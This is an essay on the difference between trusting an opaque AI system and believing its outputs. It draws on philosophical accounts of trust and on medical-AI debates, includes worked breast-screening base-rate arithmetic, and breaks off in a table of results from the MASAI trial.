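# Trusting an Opaque AI System and Believing Its Outputs

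## What it is to trust a system and what it is to believe its output

People act every day on the outputs of AI systems without being able to see how the systems produced them. Such a system takes in a photograph, a loan application or a question and returns a label, a score or a paragraph of text. Engineers can inspect every number inside it and still be unable to follow how it gets from input to output. Systems like this are called opaque, or black boxes. People mostly discuss how to treat black boxes in terms of trust. In 2019, for instance, an expert group of the European Commission issued guidelines for "trustworthy AI". But trusting a system is different from believing its output, and someone who rejects an output may lack either the trust or the belief.

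A forager photographs a yellow mushroom, and an app labels it an edible chanterelle with 94% confidence. She doesn't pick it. If a friend asks why, she might say "I don't trust this app" or "I see no reason to think that's a chanterelle". In casual conversation, the friend would take both answers to mean the same thing.

They call for different remedies. If she sees no reason to think the label true, she needs evidence about the mushroom. She could check whether its underside has the blunt ridges of a chanterelle or the proper gills of a poisonous lookalike, or show it to someone who knows the wood. Figures on the app's reliability and calibration would help too. Reliability is how often the app gives correct results under stated conditions. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the app is well calibrated, about ninety-four of a hundred labels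 at 94% should be correct.

The complaint about trust may still stand after all of this. She can be convinced that this mushroom is a chanterelle and still refuse to let the app choose the mushrooms for tomorrow's supper. She still doesn't know whether anyone has undertaken to keep the app accurate, whether they would warn her if an update broke it, or whether she could sensibly stop checking its answers.

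A good track record bears on both complaints, which is probably why people confuse them. A thousand correct labels give her reason to believe the next one and to depend on the app. But suppose she learns that the thousand photographs all came from another continent, where the lookalike does not grow. Philosophers call this a defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens a reason to believe. Her confidence in the label should drop, even if the company has sincerely promised to look after its customers.

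### Belief, acceptance and reliance

To believe a claim is to take it to be true, with more or less confidence. Belief responds to evidence for the claim, and nobody can believe something at will. If someone offers the forager a thousand pounds to believe that the mushroom is a chanterelle, she can say that it is one and perhaps even eat it, but the money won't help her believe the claim.

To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in reasoning or action, whether or not one believes it. A barrister accepts her client's innocence for the length of the trial. A walker who reads that there is a 30% chance of rain packs as though it will rain, even though he thinks it probably won't. People can accept a claim because doing so is prudent or because their job requires it, and stop accepting it when the occasion has passed.

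Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed. The expectation can be faint, as when someone caught by a rising tide relies on a rotten ladder because it is the only way up the cliff. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, a philosophical article on how trust and reliance differ, makes this feature central. It treats reliance as a kind of action, so the relevant reasons are practical ones that show relying is worthwhile. The danger of drowning is a good reason to rely on the ladder, but it is not evidence that the rungs will hold.

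### What trust adds to reliance

On most accounts, trust involves reliance of some sort and something more. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, calls this addition an "extra factor". Philosophers have never agreed on what it is.

The modern argument about trust starts with Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier noticed that people can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. If someone has poisoned food at the local shop, customers still buy there because they have to eat. They used to count on other people meaning them no harm, but now they count on new security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's goodwill, which leaves the truster open to harm if that goodwill runs out. Unlike mere reliance, trust can be betrayed.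 Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

Baier also thought of trust as entrusting, in which A leaves B in charge of some valued thing C, with some discretion over how to look after it. B can therefore fail A's trust by doing too much. Her example is a babysitter who means well but is untrustworthy in that role, because he decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it.

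In a 1996 paper that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes at length, Karen Jones kept goodwill as part of trust and added a feeling, optimism. Someone who trusts a neighbour to return the garden tools is optimistic that she will, and this emotional outlook need not rest on a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for Jones, such optimism restricts the inferences people will draw about what the one they trust is likely to do. A trusting friend, for example, does not readily conclude that lateness means contempt. Jones also held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, because only things with wills can have goodwill. She counted firms and governments as agents and allowed for artificial ones, which leaves open whether any present AI system qualifies.

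Goodwill has lost favor as the extra factor that distinguishes trust from reliance. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting particular warmth from her. Katherine Hawley proposed commitment instead. Suppose a colleague misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, and someone at the next desk gets used to eating the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague without trusting her, because the colleague has made no commitment to share her food. If the two then make a practice of eating together and discussing the next day's menu, something like a commitment appears, and the person has a right to feel wronged if the colleague doesn't bring lunch.

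Hawley's account also explains distrust. To distrust someone is to think that she has a commitment and to decline to rely on her to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust fits. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a person who trusts a colleague to remind him of a meeting and is cross when she doesn't. The mistake is his, because she had no obligation to remind him. Durán and Pozzi add that distrust, unlike a mere lack of trust, carries a moral criticism. The forager's "I don't trust this app" is therefore ambiguous. She may be accusing somebody of being likely to break a commitment, or only saying that nobody has made her one.

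Honesty alone does not ensure that someone keeps their commitments. Hawley describes a nice person who can't refuse a request and so misses every deadline, and another who overrates his own skill. Both are untrustworthy, though neither is a liar. Trustworthiness in this sense is the property that makes it fitting to trust someone, and a person can have or lack it whatever attitude anyone takes toward them. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who very likely had her patients' trust although she practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification.

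#### Deciding to trust

Richard Holton, in 1994, looked for the extra factor in the attitude of the person who trusts. She relies on the other person from what Holton called a participant stance, dealing with him as one person with another, ready to feel betrayed if he fails her and grateful if he comes through. Holton's best-known example appears in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*. A shopkeeper discovers that her new employee has just been convicted of petty theft and wonders whether to trust him with the till. Holton observed that she can simply decide to, even though she has learnt nothing new in his favour and may have no settled view on whether the money will be there at closing time. Belief is different, since she can't conclude that he is honest on the ground that it would do him good. If this is trust, then trust does not require believing that the other person will come through.

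Trust may be possible without belief, but a firm belief that the trusted party will let you down may still rule it out. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* contrasts her with a shopkeeper who cannot stop believing that the man will steal again. In handing him the till, this shopkeeper would merely be relying on him, not trusting him.

Other philosophers think that trust does involve belief. Pamela Hieronymi compares two people who each tell a friend a secret and are betrayed. One fully believed that her friend would keep quiet. The other had doubts but told her friend anyway, hoping to build trust between them. Both risked betrayal, but on Hieronymi's view only the first trusted fully. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, in which someone lends £100 to a relative with a terrible record of repayment and hopes for the best. This looks like wishing rather than trusting,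 and the natural explanation is that the lender doesn't believe the money will come back. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* keeps Holton's participant stance but not the role he gives to decision. It argues that trust is a belief held from that stance, and that this belief gives people their grounds for relying.

The odd relation between trust and evidence counts against all this. People stand by a friend as evidence of the friend's guilt mounts, and may think less of themselves if they don't. Paul Faulkner argued that someone who relies on another person only when she has evidence that he will do what she is counting on him to do does not really trust him. Baier came to think it was a mistake to sort trust under thought, feeling or will. In *Trust*, her later lectures on the subject, she held that if it belongs to any of them, it belongs to all three.

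Whether trust is a belief is still disputed, but the answer matters less here than one might expect. Even if trust is a belief, it is the belief that the trusted party will do as she undertook, not the belief that the mushroom is a chanterelle. The dispute does affect what a manager can achieve by instruction. If Holton is right, staff who are told "trust your new colleague" can do so simply by deciding to. But a manager who wants them to believe what the colleague says has to supply evidence. The same is true of a manager who has bought software and wants staff to believe its output.

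#### Trust without questions

Each of these accounts makes trust an attitude towards an agent. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust that people can have towards objects such as a rope. To trust something, in his sense, is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. Most people trust the ground, and walk on it while thinking of other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they test each step, so they rely on the ground without trusting it. They are disappointed if it gives way there, but feel something much closer to betrayal if it gives way on an ordinary path. Nguyen explains this reaction by saying that they had made the ground a part of their own functioning, like a hand or a memory. Because this kind of trust is a disposition not to question, it comes in degrees and a passing doubt does not end it.

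Nguyen offers this as one form of trust alongside those that Baier and Hawley describe. He reports that philosophers who work on trust find "trusting the ground" a bizarre expression, and Durán and Pozzi would call it a figure of speech, like "trusting" a car to start on a cold morning. Sanford Goldberg raises a subtler objection, that when a person feels betrayed by her phone's failure, the feeling is really aimed at the company that made it. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about what the rope has been through, not what its manufacturer intended. He adds that the builders of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work inside, so trust in a system can't consist only of trust in its builders.

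That reply seems right about what people do, though it doesn't show that they are wise to do it. The unquestioning attitude saves attention, which makes it useful but also makes defeaters harder to notice. All trust appears to involve some reduction in checking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a woman who trusts a driver to go straight home no longer trusts him if she follows him the whole way in a second car, although she could buy extra insurance and still trust him. *Caveat Usor*, a paper that applies Nguyen's account to AI, tries to preserve trust while leaving room for defeaters. It proposes vigilance, meaning a standing readiness to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. Actively searching for such signs would be incompatible with trust. But a user who has stopped looking may miss the signs, and an opaque system may show few of them.

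### Believing a claim and believing a speaker

Belief also takes more than one form, and one of them, believing a person, closely resembles trust. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked what it is to believe a person, as opposed to believing what the person says. Suppose a man who intends to deceive says the opposite of what he thinks, but he is mistaken, so his statement is true. A listener who knows that he is both deceitful and mistaken can work this out, and she will believe the statement because he made it. Yet she doesn't believe him, because she is using his statement as she would use a reading from a gauge with a known error.

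*Getting Told and Being Believed* builds on this contrast to argue that a speaker who tells somebody something takes responsibility for its being true, which gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it from ordinary evidence. A muddy boot print is evidence that someone crossed the garden, but no one has vouched for it. The forager can treat the app's label as the same kind of evidence, provided she knows how reliably such labels correspond to real chanterelles. To believe the app as she would believe a speaker, she would need somebody or something to have vouched for the label.

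H. H. Price made a related distinction between belief "that" and belief "in". The object of belief "that" is a proposition, such as that Rome's traditional founding date is 753 BC, while the object of belief "in" is a person, a thing or an event. For centuries, Price remarked, Englishmen believed in the sea, and people at the start of a war often believe in their country's victory. The Englishmen valued the sea, which is more than thinking that it existed.

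People use "trust" in the same two ways: they trust that something will happen, and they trust someone. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls the first the predictive sense. To trust that the ice will hold is to rely on its holding and to believe that it will. If it cracks, the person relying on it is disappointed but can't accuse it of betrayal. Much everyday talk of trusting a machine probably refers only to predictive trust. *Faith, Trust, and Proportionate Resilience* (Fischer, 2024) distinguishes general trust in a person from particular trust, which is trusting a person for something, and warns against inferring the general kind from a single instance of the particular kind. A woman may trust her neighbour to water the plants but not to mind her daughter. Similarly, the question "Do you trust this system?" doesn't specify what the system is being trusted to do.

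People can trust a speaker and believe a particular claim, do only one of these, or do neither. A buyer who thinks a car dealer is a crook can still believe what he says about the new clutch because she has called the garage that fitted it. Trust without belief is just as common. A man who would leave his children with his father for a month may still allow six hours for a drive his father says takes four. Most people who ask a familiar pharmacist whether to take a tablet with food both trust her and believe her answer, while most who get an email about an unexpected inheritance neither trust the sender nor believe the claim. The son differs from Holton's shopkeeper because he has full confidence in his father and doubts only one claim, whereas the shopkeeper trusts a man without being confident that he will live up to that trust.

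Some people would rather do without the vocabulary of trust. The forum post *on trust* argues that when a friend passes on a finding, the listener need only ask what they in fact believe about it, given what they know of the friend, and that asking whether they "should" trust her adds an unnecessary layer. This is good advice for a single claim. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to leave another person in charge of a till or let a program run overnight, because there may be no claim to assess yet, and they have to judge what the person or program will do unobserved.

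### Opacity, explanation and justification

The forager might also complain, "I can't see how it got there", which can mean more than one thing. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) use Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. A model has training opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say how its training data led to its parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour. It has inference opacity when they cannot say why it gives a certain output for a certain input. Training is opaque because the result is so sensitive to small changes in the data, even in the order of the examples. Inference becomes opaque when a model has more parameters than a person can hold in short-term memory.

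A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. A long randomised search might end in a list of six if-then rules. Anyone could apply the rules to a mushroom and see why they yield "chanterelle", even if nobody could say why the search settled on those six. When the forager wonders why the app gave this label, inference opacity is the obstacle. Training opacity matters more when she asks whether she can keep depending on the app after its makers retrain it, because nobody can predict from the new data what the new model will do, and last year's record describes only the old one. Hatherley and colleagues also list simpler sources of opacity, such as deliberate concealment and users' lack of technical knowledge. A company could remove the first by publishing its code, and a course in statistics might remove the second, but neither would help much with a model that is opaque because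 of its size.

Someone who examines the inner workings of an AI system may be able to explain an output by identifying what caused the system to give it. A justification is a reason why the output is correct, and it need not involve those causes. Suppose a schoolboy writes that seven eights are fifty-six because he copied it from the girl beside him. The copying fully explains his answer, but the answer is justified by the fact that seven rows of eight make fifty-six, which played no part in his writing it. If the girl had made a mistake, he would have written something false, and the copying would have explained it just as well.

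It is easy to confuse explaining an output with justifying belief in it. Hatherley and colleagues describe what Maya Krishnan calls the justification problem, the worry that clinicians who can't understand how a system reasons are not justified in accepting what it recommends. But figures on a system's reliability can help to justify accepting a recommendation without explaining how the system produced it. An explanation can also affect whether a belief is justified, though in a more limited way. If it reveals that the app responded to the wicker basket at the edge of the photograph, the forager still doesn't know what the mushroom is, but she does know that the app's label is no reason to think it's a chanterelle.

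### One word for two attitudes

Much of the technical work on explanation uses "trust" for everything discussed so far. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, as quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, wants explainable AI to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the systems they work with. One of the best-known methods is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which highlights the features of an input that contributed most to the output. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who introduced it in 2016, did distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use.

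The distinction between one output and the system behind it is useful, but it is easy to mistake for the distinction between belief and trust. Acting on a prediction does not require believing it. If the app had labelled the mushroom poisonous with 20% confidence, the forager would have been sensible to throw it away even while thinking it was probably harmless. She would have accepted the warning, in the sense of using it as a premise, and would count as trusting the prediction. Trusting a model, on this account, is an expectation about its future performance, which is Faulkner's predictive trust. It includes neither Hawley's commitment nor the possibility of betrayal, and it leaves open whether the user has stopped checking.

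When a researcher reports that an explanation raised users' trust, the users may have become more confident that an output was true, more willing to act on it, or less inclined to check it. By itself, evidence for the output could be expected to produce only the first of these changes. In a study cited by Hatherley and colleagues, Malin Eiband and colleagues compared genuine explanations with placebo ones, which offered no insight into the recommendation they came with. Users reported similar levels of trust in both cases, though the placebo explanations gave them no evidence to support it.

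## A diagnosis from a system the doctor cannot inspect

A radiologist who reads mammograms with the help of software is in much the same position as the forager, except that a mistake harms someone else. The software marks a patch of the image and gives it a score. The radiologist can look at the patch but can't see how the software reached the score. Philosophers and doctors have argued about cases like this in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* since 2020. Some were mainly interested in trust and others in belief, so they disagree less than they seem to.

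### Reliable but not trustworthy

Hatherley argued in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) that a medical AI system can be reliable but can't be trustworthy. He considers two accounts of what trust adds to reliance, which his argument depends on.

On the first account, trusting someone involves a view of her motives. Russell Hardin held that to trust someone is to believe that she takes your interests into account because they are yours, while for Baier and Jones the relevant motive is goodwill. On the other account, trusting someone places her under an obligation, and people can blame her if she doesn't try to meet it.

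An AI system can't satisfy either account. It has no motives, so it can't have good ones. If it misses a tumour and the patient dies, it makes no sense to blame the software, and people instead hold the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible. Hatherley thinks people can no more trust an AI system than they can trust the sun to rise in the east, and he would prefer the European Commission's experts to talk about "reliable AI".

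Hatherley's point is about more than vocabulary because he thinks AI may overtake doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment. As long as AI remains a tool like a stethoscope, he thinks patients will go on trusting the doctor who uses it. But he cites Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch for the principle that someone who knows of a more accurate source should treat it as an expert and bring their own verdicts into line with it. A doctor who did this would still see patients, but would no longer decide the diagnosis. Patients would then depend on something they can't trust, and would lose part of a relationship that has value in itself and makes them more willing to disclose sensitive information and stick to a treatment.

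There was little evidence for the prediction in 2020, as Hatherley acknowledged. He cited a review that found 31,587 articles, only 14 of which compared doctors and AI systems on the same test data. The evidence is stronger now, at least for breast screening.

It is less certain that patients will lose trust in a doctor because he defers to the software. A doctor already accepts a laboratory analyser's reading of a patient's potassium, and patients don't seem to trust him any less for it. They trust him to order sensible tests, to notice when a result doesn't fit and to be honest about what it means. Software that reads images better than he does takes over one part of his work. If it took over enough parts, patients might have little left to trust him for, but that depends on how hospitals divide the work.

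Even if Hatherley is right, a patient may still have good reason to believe the diagnosis. He allows that the system can be reliable, and whether the diagnosis is true depends on that reliability. His argument is about trusting the system, so it does not give the patient a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that Hatherley reaches his conclusion by assuming that trust exists only between humans. On their account, trusting a medical AI system means relying on it while doing little to monitor or control whatever makes it trustworthy. This resembles Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. A radiologist who relies on the software trusts it if he rarely compares its scores with his own reading, but not if he compares every one. Neither reliance nor trust requires the software to have motives. In related work, they distinguish "simple"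 trust, a bare willingness to rely on a system, from "reflective" trust, a willingness based on an assessment of its reliability. They also describe "paradigmatic" trust, in which someone stops assessing the system only after earlier assessments have turned out well.

*When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a recent paper on how algorithms affect clinical judgement, calls trust in Ferrario and colleagues' sense a thinner kind of reliance. That seems fair, because Ferrario and colleagues haven't shown that software can have goodwill or bear obligations. They have given the word "trust" another use, which is practical because hospitals have to decide how closely staff should check the software. But an exhausted radiologist who has stopped checking also trusts it in the simple sense, and no hospital should welcome that. Whether he was right to stop depends on how often the software is wrong and on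 which kinds of image.

Others have defended trust in medical AI on different grounds. *Intentional machines* appeals to the human intentions that AI systems embody. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust allows such systems to be trustworthy.

De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, focus on the hospital and take no side on this. They extend Hawley's commitment account to institutions, although Hawley thought the distinction between trust and reliance was unnecessary for groups. A hospital can commit to monitoring the software for errors, for example, and then fail to do so. Hatherley had set aside trust in institutions, but it is probably the kind of trust that matters most to a patient whose scan is processed by software.

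A patient who refuses the software may therefore be judging the hospital. De Proost and Pozzi mention an algorithm US hospitals used to allocate care, which referred Black patients at a considerably lower rate than white patients. Someone who distrusts a hospital for that sort of reason hasn't misunderstood the accuracy figures, and asking her for more trust won't help. *Before and beyond trust* uses care.data, an English scheme to pool patients' medical records, to show how such appeals can backfire when people already doubt they have good reasons to trust.

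### Computational reliabilism

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) mainly ask when a doctor is justified in believing what an opaque system outputs, though they write of "trusting" results. They answer that the doctor is justified when a reliable process produced the output.

They first argue that transparency can't do this. To make a diagnostic program transparent, engineers often add a second program that produces, say, a heat map of the parts of the image that led to the diagnosis. The doctor may find the heat map persuasive, but she needs some reason to think that it shows what the diagnostic program did, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. If the engineers add a third program to check the second, she needs a reason to trust that one too.

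Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations. It is based on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, a woman with good eyesight who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is coming, even if she knows nothing about optics. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff who can't retrace its calculations are still justified in believing that a dose is right, because dose-AI is reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) calls the theory an "externalist" epistemology of algorithms. Externalists hold that a belief can be justified by facts the believer can't see for herself.

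The formal statement of the theory compares two probabilities. Let T be the claim that a system's next set of results is trustworthy, R the claim that the system is reliable, and L the claim that an unreliable system produced its earlier good results by luck. Then

P(T | R) > P(T | L).

This explains why a run of correct doses isn't enough. A lucky run gives no reason to expect the next dose to be right. But the inequality doesn't determine how often a system has to be right to count as reliable.

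Doctors also need some way of telling that a system is reliable. Durán and Formanek gave four indicators, and Durán and Jongsma add a fifth for medical AI:

- Verification and validation. Developers verify a program by comparing its solutions with known ones, and validate it by comparing its outputs with experimental data. For mammography software, the data might be biopsy results.
- Robustness analysis, which shows whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of, for instance, a poor simplification.
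- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of specialists who evaluate the system and approve its use.
- Transparency, in the sense of information about the inner workings of the algorithm.

Durán and Jongsma focus most on expert knowledge, partly because a system reliable in one hospital may be less so in another. They mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

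The fifth indicator is surprising after their argument against transparency. They even call transparency necessary, though they present computational reliabilism as a theory that doesn't require it. Their argument about the second program seems too strong. If people can test an opaque diagnostic program against biopsies, they can also test an opaque heat map, for example by covering the area it highlights and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. A heat map that passed many such tests would be some evidence of what the program was responding to. It makes more sense to treat transparency as one kind of evidence for reliability, which doctors can do without if they have enough evidence of other kinds.

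A diagnosis may sometimes be worth using without an explanation. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that opaque systems can meet an acceptable standard of care without explanations, and that models simple enough to follow may be less accurate, especially at classifying images. He acknowledges that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others dispute this trade-off. Rudin wants to keep black boxes out of high-stakes medicine and use models that people can follow.

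In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma said that their list of indicators was never meant to be complete and that they had not ranked its items. They were happy to add Thomas Grote's proposal that a system should report its uncertainty, though they agreed with him that this would not be enough by itself. They also said that trust comes in degrees, depending on how well a system does on the indicators. An open list is easier to defend than a closed one, but it gives a hospital less guidance. Two hospitals could weigh the same evidence about the same software differently and reach opposite decisions, and nothing in the theory would show which was wrong.

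### Why a justified belief does not settle what to do

Durán and Jongsma think that being justified in believing a result is not enough to justify a doctor in acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm finds that a premature baby has an increased risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once because the infection could kill. Another waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both believe the algorithm and would call their policy "safety first". The first doctor risks treating healthy babies and the second risks treating sick ones too late, and more evidence that the algorithm is reliable would not resolve their disagreement.

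Doctors and patients may also care about different things. An algorithm might rank treatments by how long patients survive, while this patient would rather suffer less. Durán and Jongsma point out that the threat to her autonomy comes from the lack of choice and would remain even if the algorithm were transparent. They recommend that the system offer several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that she can discuss them with her doctor. The doctor must be able to explain what each treatment would mean for her, but he can do this without explaining the algorithm. Whether she is also owed reasons for a decision is a separate question. Durán and Jongsma think the doctor can still be held responsible, since doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain.

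Ganapini (2021), in a commentary on the article, separates "doxastic" trust, which is coming to believe what a source says, from "pragmatic" trust, which is treating what it says as sufficient reason for a decision. Pragmatic trust is close to acceptance. She takes Durán and Jongsma to be saying that doctors may often have doxastic trust in an algorithm but should rarely have pragmatic trust in it.

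In their reply to commentators, Durán and Jongsma say that a doctor who uses such a system should understand the data that went into it and how good they are, be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure in question, and notice if his own skills are declining. He does not need to be a programmer. Expecting him to judge outputs conflicts with the deference that Hatherley expects. If the software is better than the doctor at reading images, some of its correct outputs will look unreasonable to him, and he will make the diagnosis worse by overruling them. He can safely reject an output when he has information that was not available to the software, such as that the patient has a scar from earlier surgery or that an image was mislabelled. A mere feeling that the score is too high is a much weaker reason to reject it.

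### What to believe after a positive result

Durán and Jongsma call justified belief necessary but not sufficient for action. Breast screening is a good test of this claim because doctors who screen routinely act on a possibility they believe to be false. Suppose that 8 in every 1,000 women who attend have breast cancer, and that the software flags 90% of the women who have cancer (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Suppose also, for now, that no radiologist looks at the images.

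Of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer and 9,920 do not. The software flags 72 of the 80 and misses 8. It clears 9,424 of the healthy women and wrongly flags the other 496. So 72 of the 568 women it flags (12.7%) have cancer, and 9,424 of the 9,432 it clears (99.9%) are healthy.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Before the test, the odds that a woman has cancer are 8 to 992, or 1 to 124. A positive result is 18 times as likely if she has cancer as if she doesn't, since 90% divided by 5% is 18. Multiplying the initial odds by 18 gives odds of 18 to 124, a probability of 12.7%.

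A doctor who has just seen a positive result should therefore not believe that the patient has cancer, because she is about seven times as likely not to have it. He should still call her back. A recall usually means more images, perhaps an ultrasound or a biopsy, and some frightening days of waiting. In this example, about 6.9 healthy women go through that for every cancer found, so recalling every woman with a positive result is worthwhile if finding one cancer early does more than 6.9 times as much good as an unnecessary recall does harm. Most people would think it does, but the same result would fall far short of justifying chemotherapy.

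Durán and Jongsma can reply that the doctor does act on a justified belief, which is that the woman's chance of having cancer is about one in eight. This is a good reply, and it fits their requirement for treatment, which is reliable knowledge that a treatment is *likely* to benefit the patient. But a hurried reader would take a different belief from the screen than the one that justifies the recall. If the software displays the word "cancer", the doctor has to turn it into "one in eight" himself, and he can do so only if he knows how common cancer is among the women being screened.

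If the software were used on women who had come to a clinic with a lump, and one in five of them had cancer, a positive result would be right about 82% of the time, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. The doctor might then reasonably believe that the patient had cancer, although the software would be the same.

The negative results are less impressive than they look. A woman the software clears has a 99.9% chance of being free of cancer, but her chance was already 99.2% before the test. The test reduces her risk from 1 in 125 to about 1 in 1,180. Her doctor can believe that she is healthy and still tell her to come straight back if she finds a lump.

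These numbers also complicate the idea of a reliable process. Over all 10,000 women, the software is right 9,496 times (95%). A program that printed "no cancer" for everyone would be right 9,920 times and would be useless. If reliability is just the share of true results, the useless program is more reliable. A reliabilist also has to decide whether the relevant process is reading all the software's results, which gives a true answer 95% of the time, or reading its positive results as diagnoses, which gives a true answer 12.7% of the time. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Only the second figure helps a doctor who has a positive result.

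### Reliable for whom, and who checks

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) give a partial answer in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. They accept that people can sometimes be justified in believing the results of opaque systems. But they think Durán and Formanek attached reliability to the wrong thing. A belief about a result comes from both the software and the reader's mental processes, so the whole process has to be reliable.

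Their main example is a rescue robot from a German research project called KIARA, which police could send into a building that might contain a dirty bomb. Its screen might show the label "door, 100%". A novice will probably conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but the current version covers only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could think a contaminated laboratory is safe. The same output can be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. In later work Durán also says that the process includes more than the algorithm, although Schmidt and Blatt complain that he doesn't develop the point.

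In the screening example, a doctor who reads each flag as "she has cancer" will be wrong seven times out of eight, while a colleague who reads it as "she has about a one in eight chance of cancer" will have well-calibrated beliefs from the same software. Half an hour of teaching about base rates could improve the first doctor's beliefs more than a better algorithm would.

Schmidt and Blatt also want the standard for reliability to rise with the stakes. They draw on a debate about pragmatic encroachment, the idea that practical consequences affect whether someone knows something or is justified in believing it. Suppose you want to make a deposit on a Friday, but you see a long queue at the bank and decide to come back the next day because you remember it being open on Saturdays. People will tend to agree that you know it will be open if little depends on the deposit, but if missing it would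 be disastrous, they may say that you don't know and ought to check the opening hours. Similarly, Schmidt and Blatt hold that a medical diagnostic system needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable than a system whose mistakes do little harm. The standard may also have to distinguish between false positives and false negatives, and between social groups.

Hospitals should surely demand more evidence when more depends on it. It is less clear whether the stakes change what a doctor should *believe*. If the cancer in the example were twice as deadly, a positive result would still be right 12.7% of the time. The doctor would have a stronger reason to recall the patient, but no more reason to think she was ill. Philosophers who reject pragmatic encroachment can say the same about the bank case. Your evidence about the opening hours is equally good in both versions, and the stakes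 affect only whether you should act on it without checking. A defender of encroachment can accept that the probability stays the same but hold that the stakes determine how high it must be for someone to count as knowing. The hospital should do much the same thing on either view.

Schmidt and Blatt's third amendment reintroduces trust. Most doctors can't carry out a validation study or a robustness analysis, and patients certainly can't. Schmidt and Blatt argue that both groups need certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and that experts continue to scrutinise. Developers would have to give certifiers a "construction model" that sets out the main design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. This still requires some transparency, but the certifier receives it on everyone else's behalf. Certifiers should also check how users are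 trained, and may run something like a clinical trial.

If this is right, a doctor's belief in a result usually depends on a belief that the system is reliable, which depends on what other people say about it. A certifier has made a commitment, can break it and can deserve blame for doing so, so it meets Hatherley's conditions for trust, or at least comes much closer than the software does. Most people can get evidence about the software only by trusting the certifier, although that trust does not replace the evidence.

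Even when the software is reliable and certified, its opacity may still prevent the doctor from knowing that its output is correct, as Eva Schmidt, Paul Martin Putora and Rianne Fijten argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (2025). In their example, a doctor uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system works and the prediction is correct. But such systems sometimes malfunction, and because this one is opaque, he would not have noticed a malfunction and would have believed a wrong prediction just as readily. They conclude that he is lucky to be right, and that someone who is right by luck in a matter this serious doesn't have knowledge.

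One could object that doctors can't tell a faulty blood analyser from a working one by looking at a potassium level either, and few people conclude that doctors never know a patient's potassium. But laboratories regularly run control samples through their analysers, so someone would probably catch the fault. An undetected malfunction may therefore threaten the doctor's knowledge more than opacity does. A hospital could reduce that threat by regularly running cases with known outcomes through the software, which would remain as opaque as before. Even if Schmidt, Putora and Fijten are right, the radiologist still has the same reason to recall a woman, because he never claimed to know that she had cancer.

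### What a large trial can show

The best evidence so far about AI in breast screening comes from a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

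The researchers published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The most important measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. These cancers tend to be more dangerous, and the radiologists could have caught many of them. The table combines these results with the detection figures the team published in 2025.

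| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
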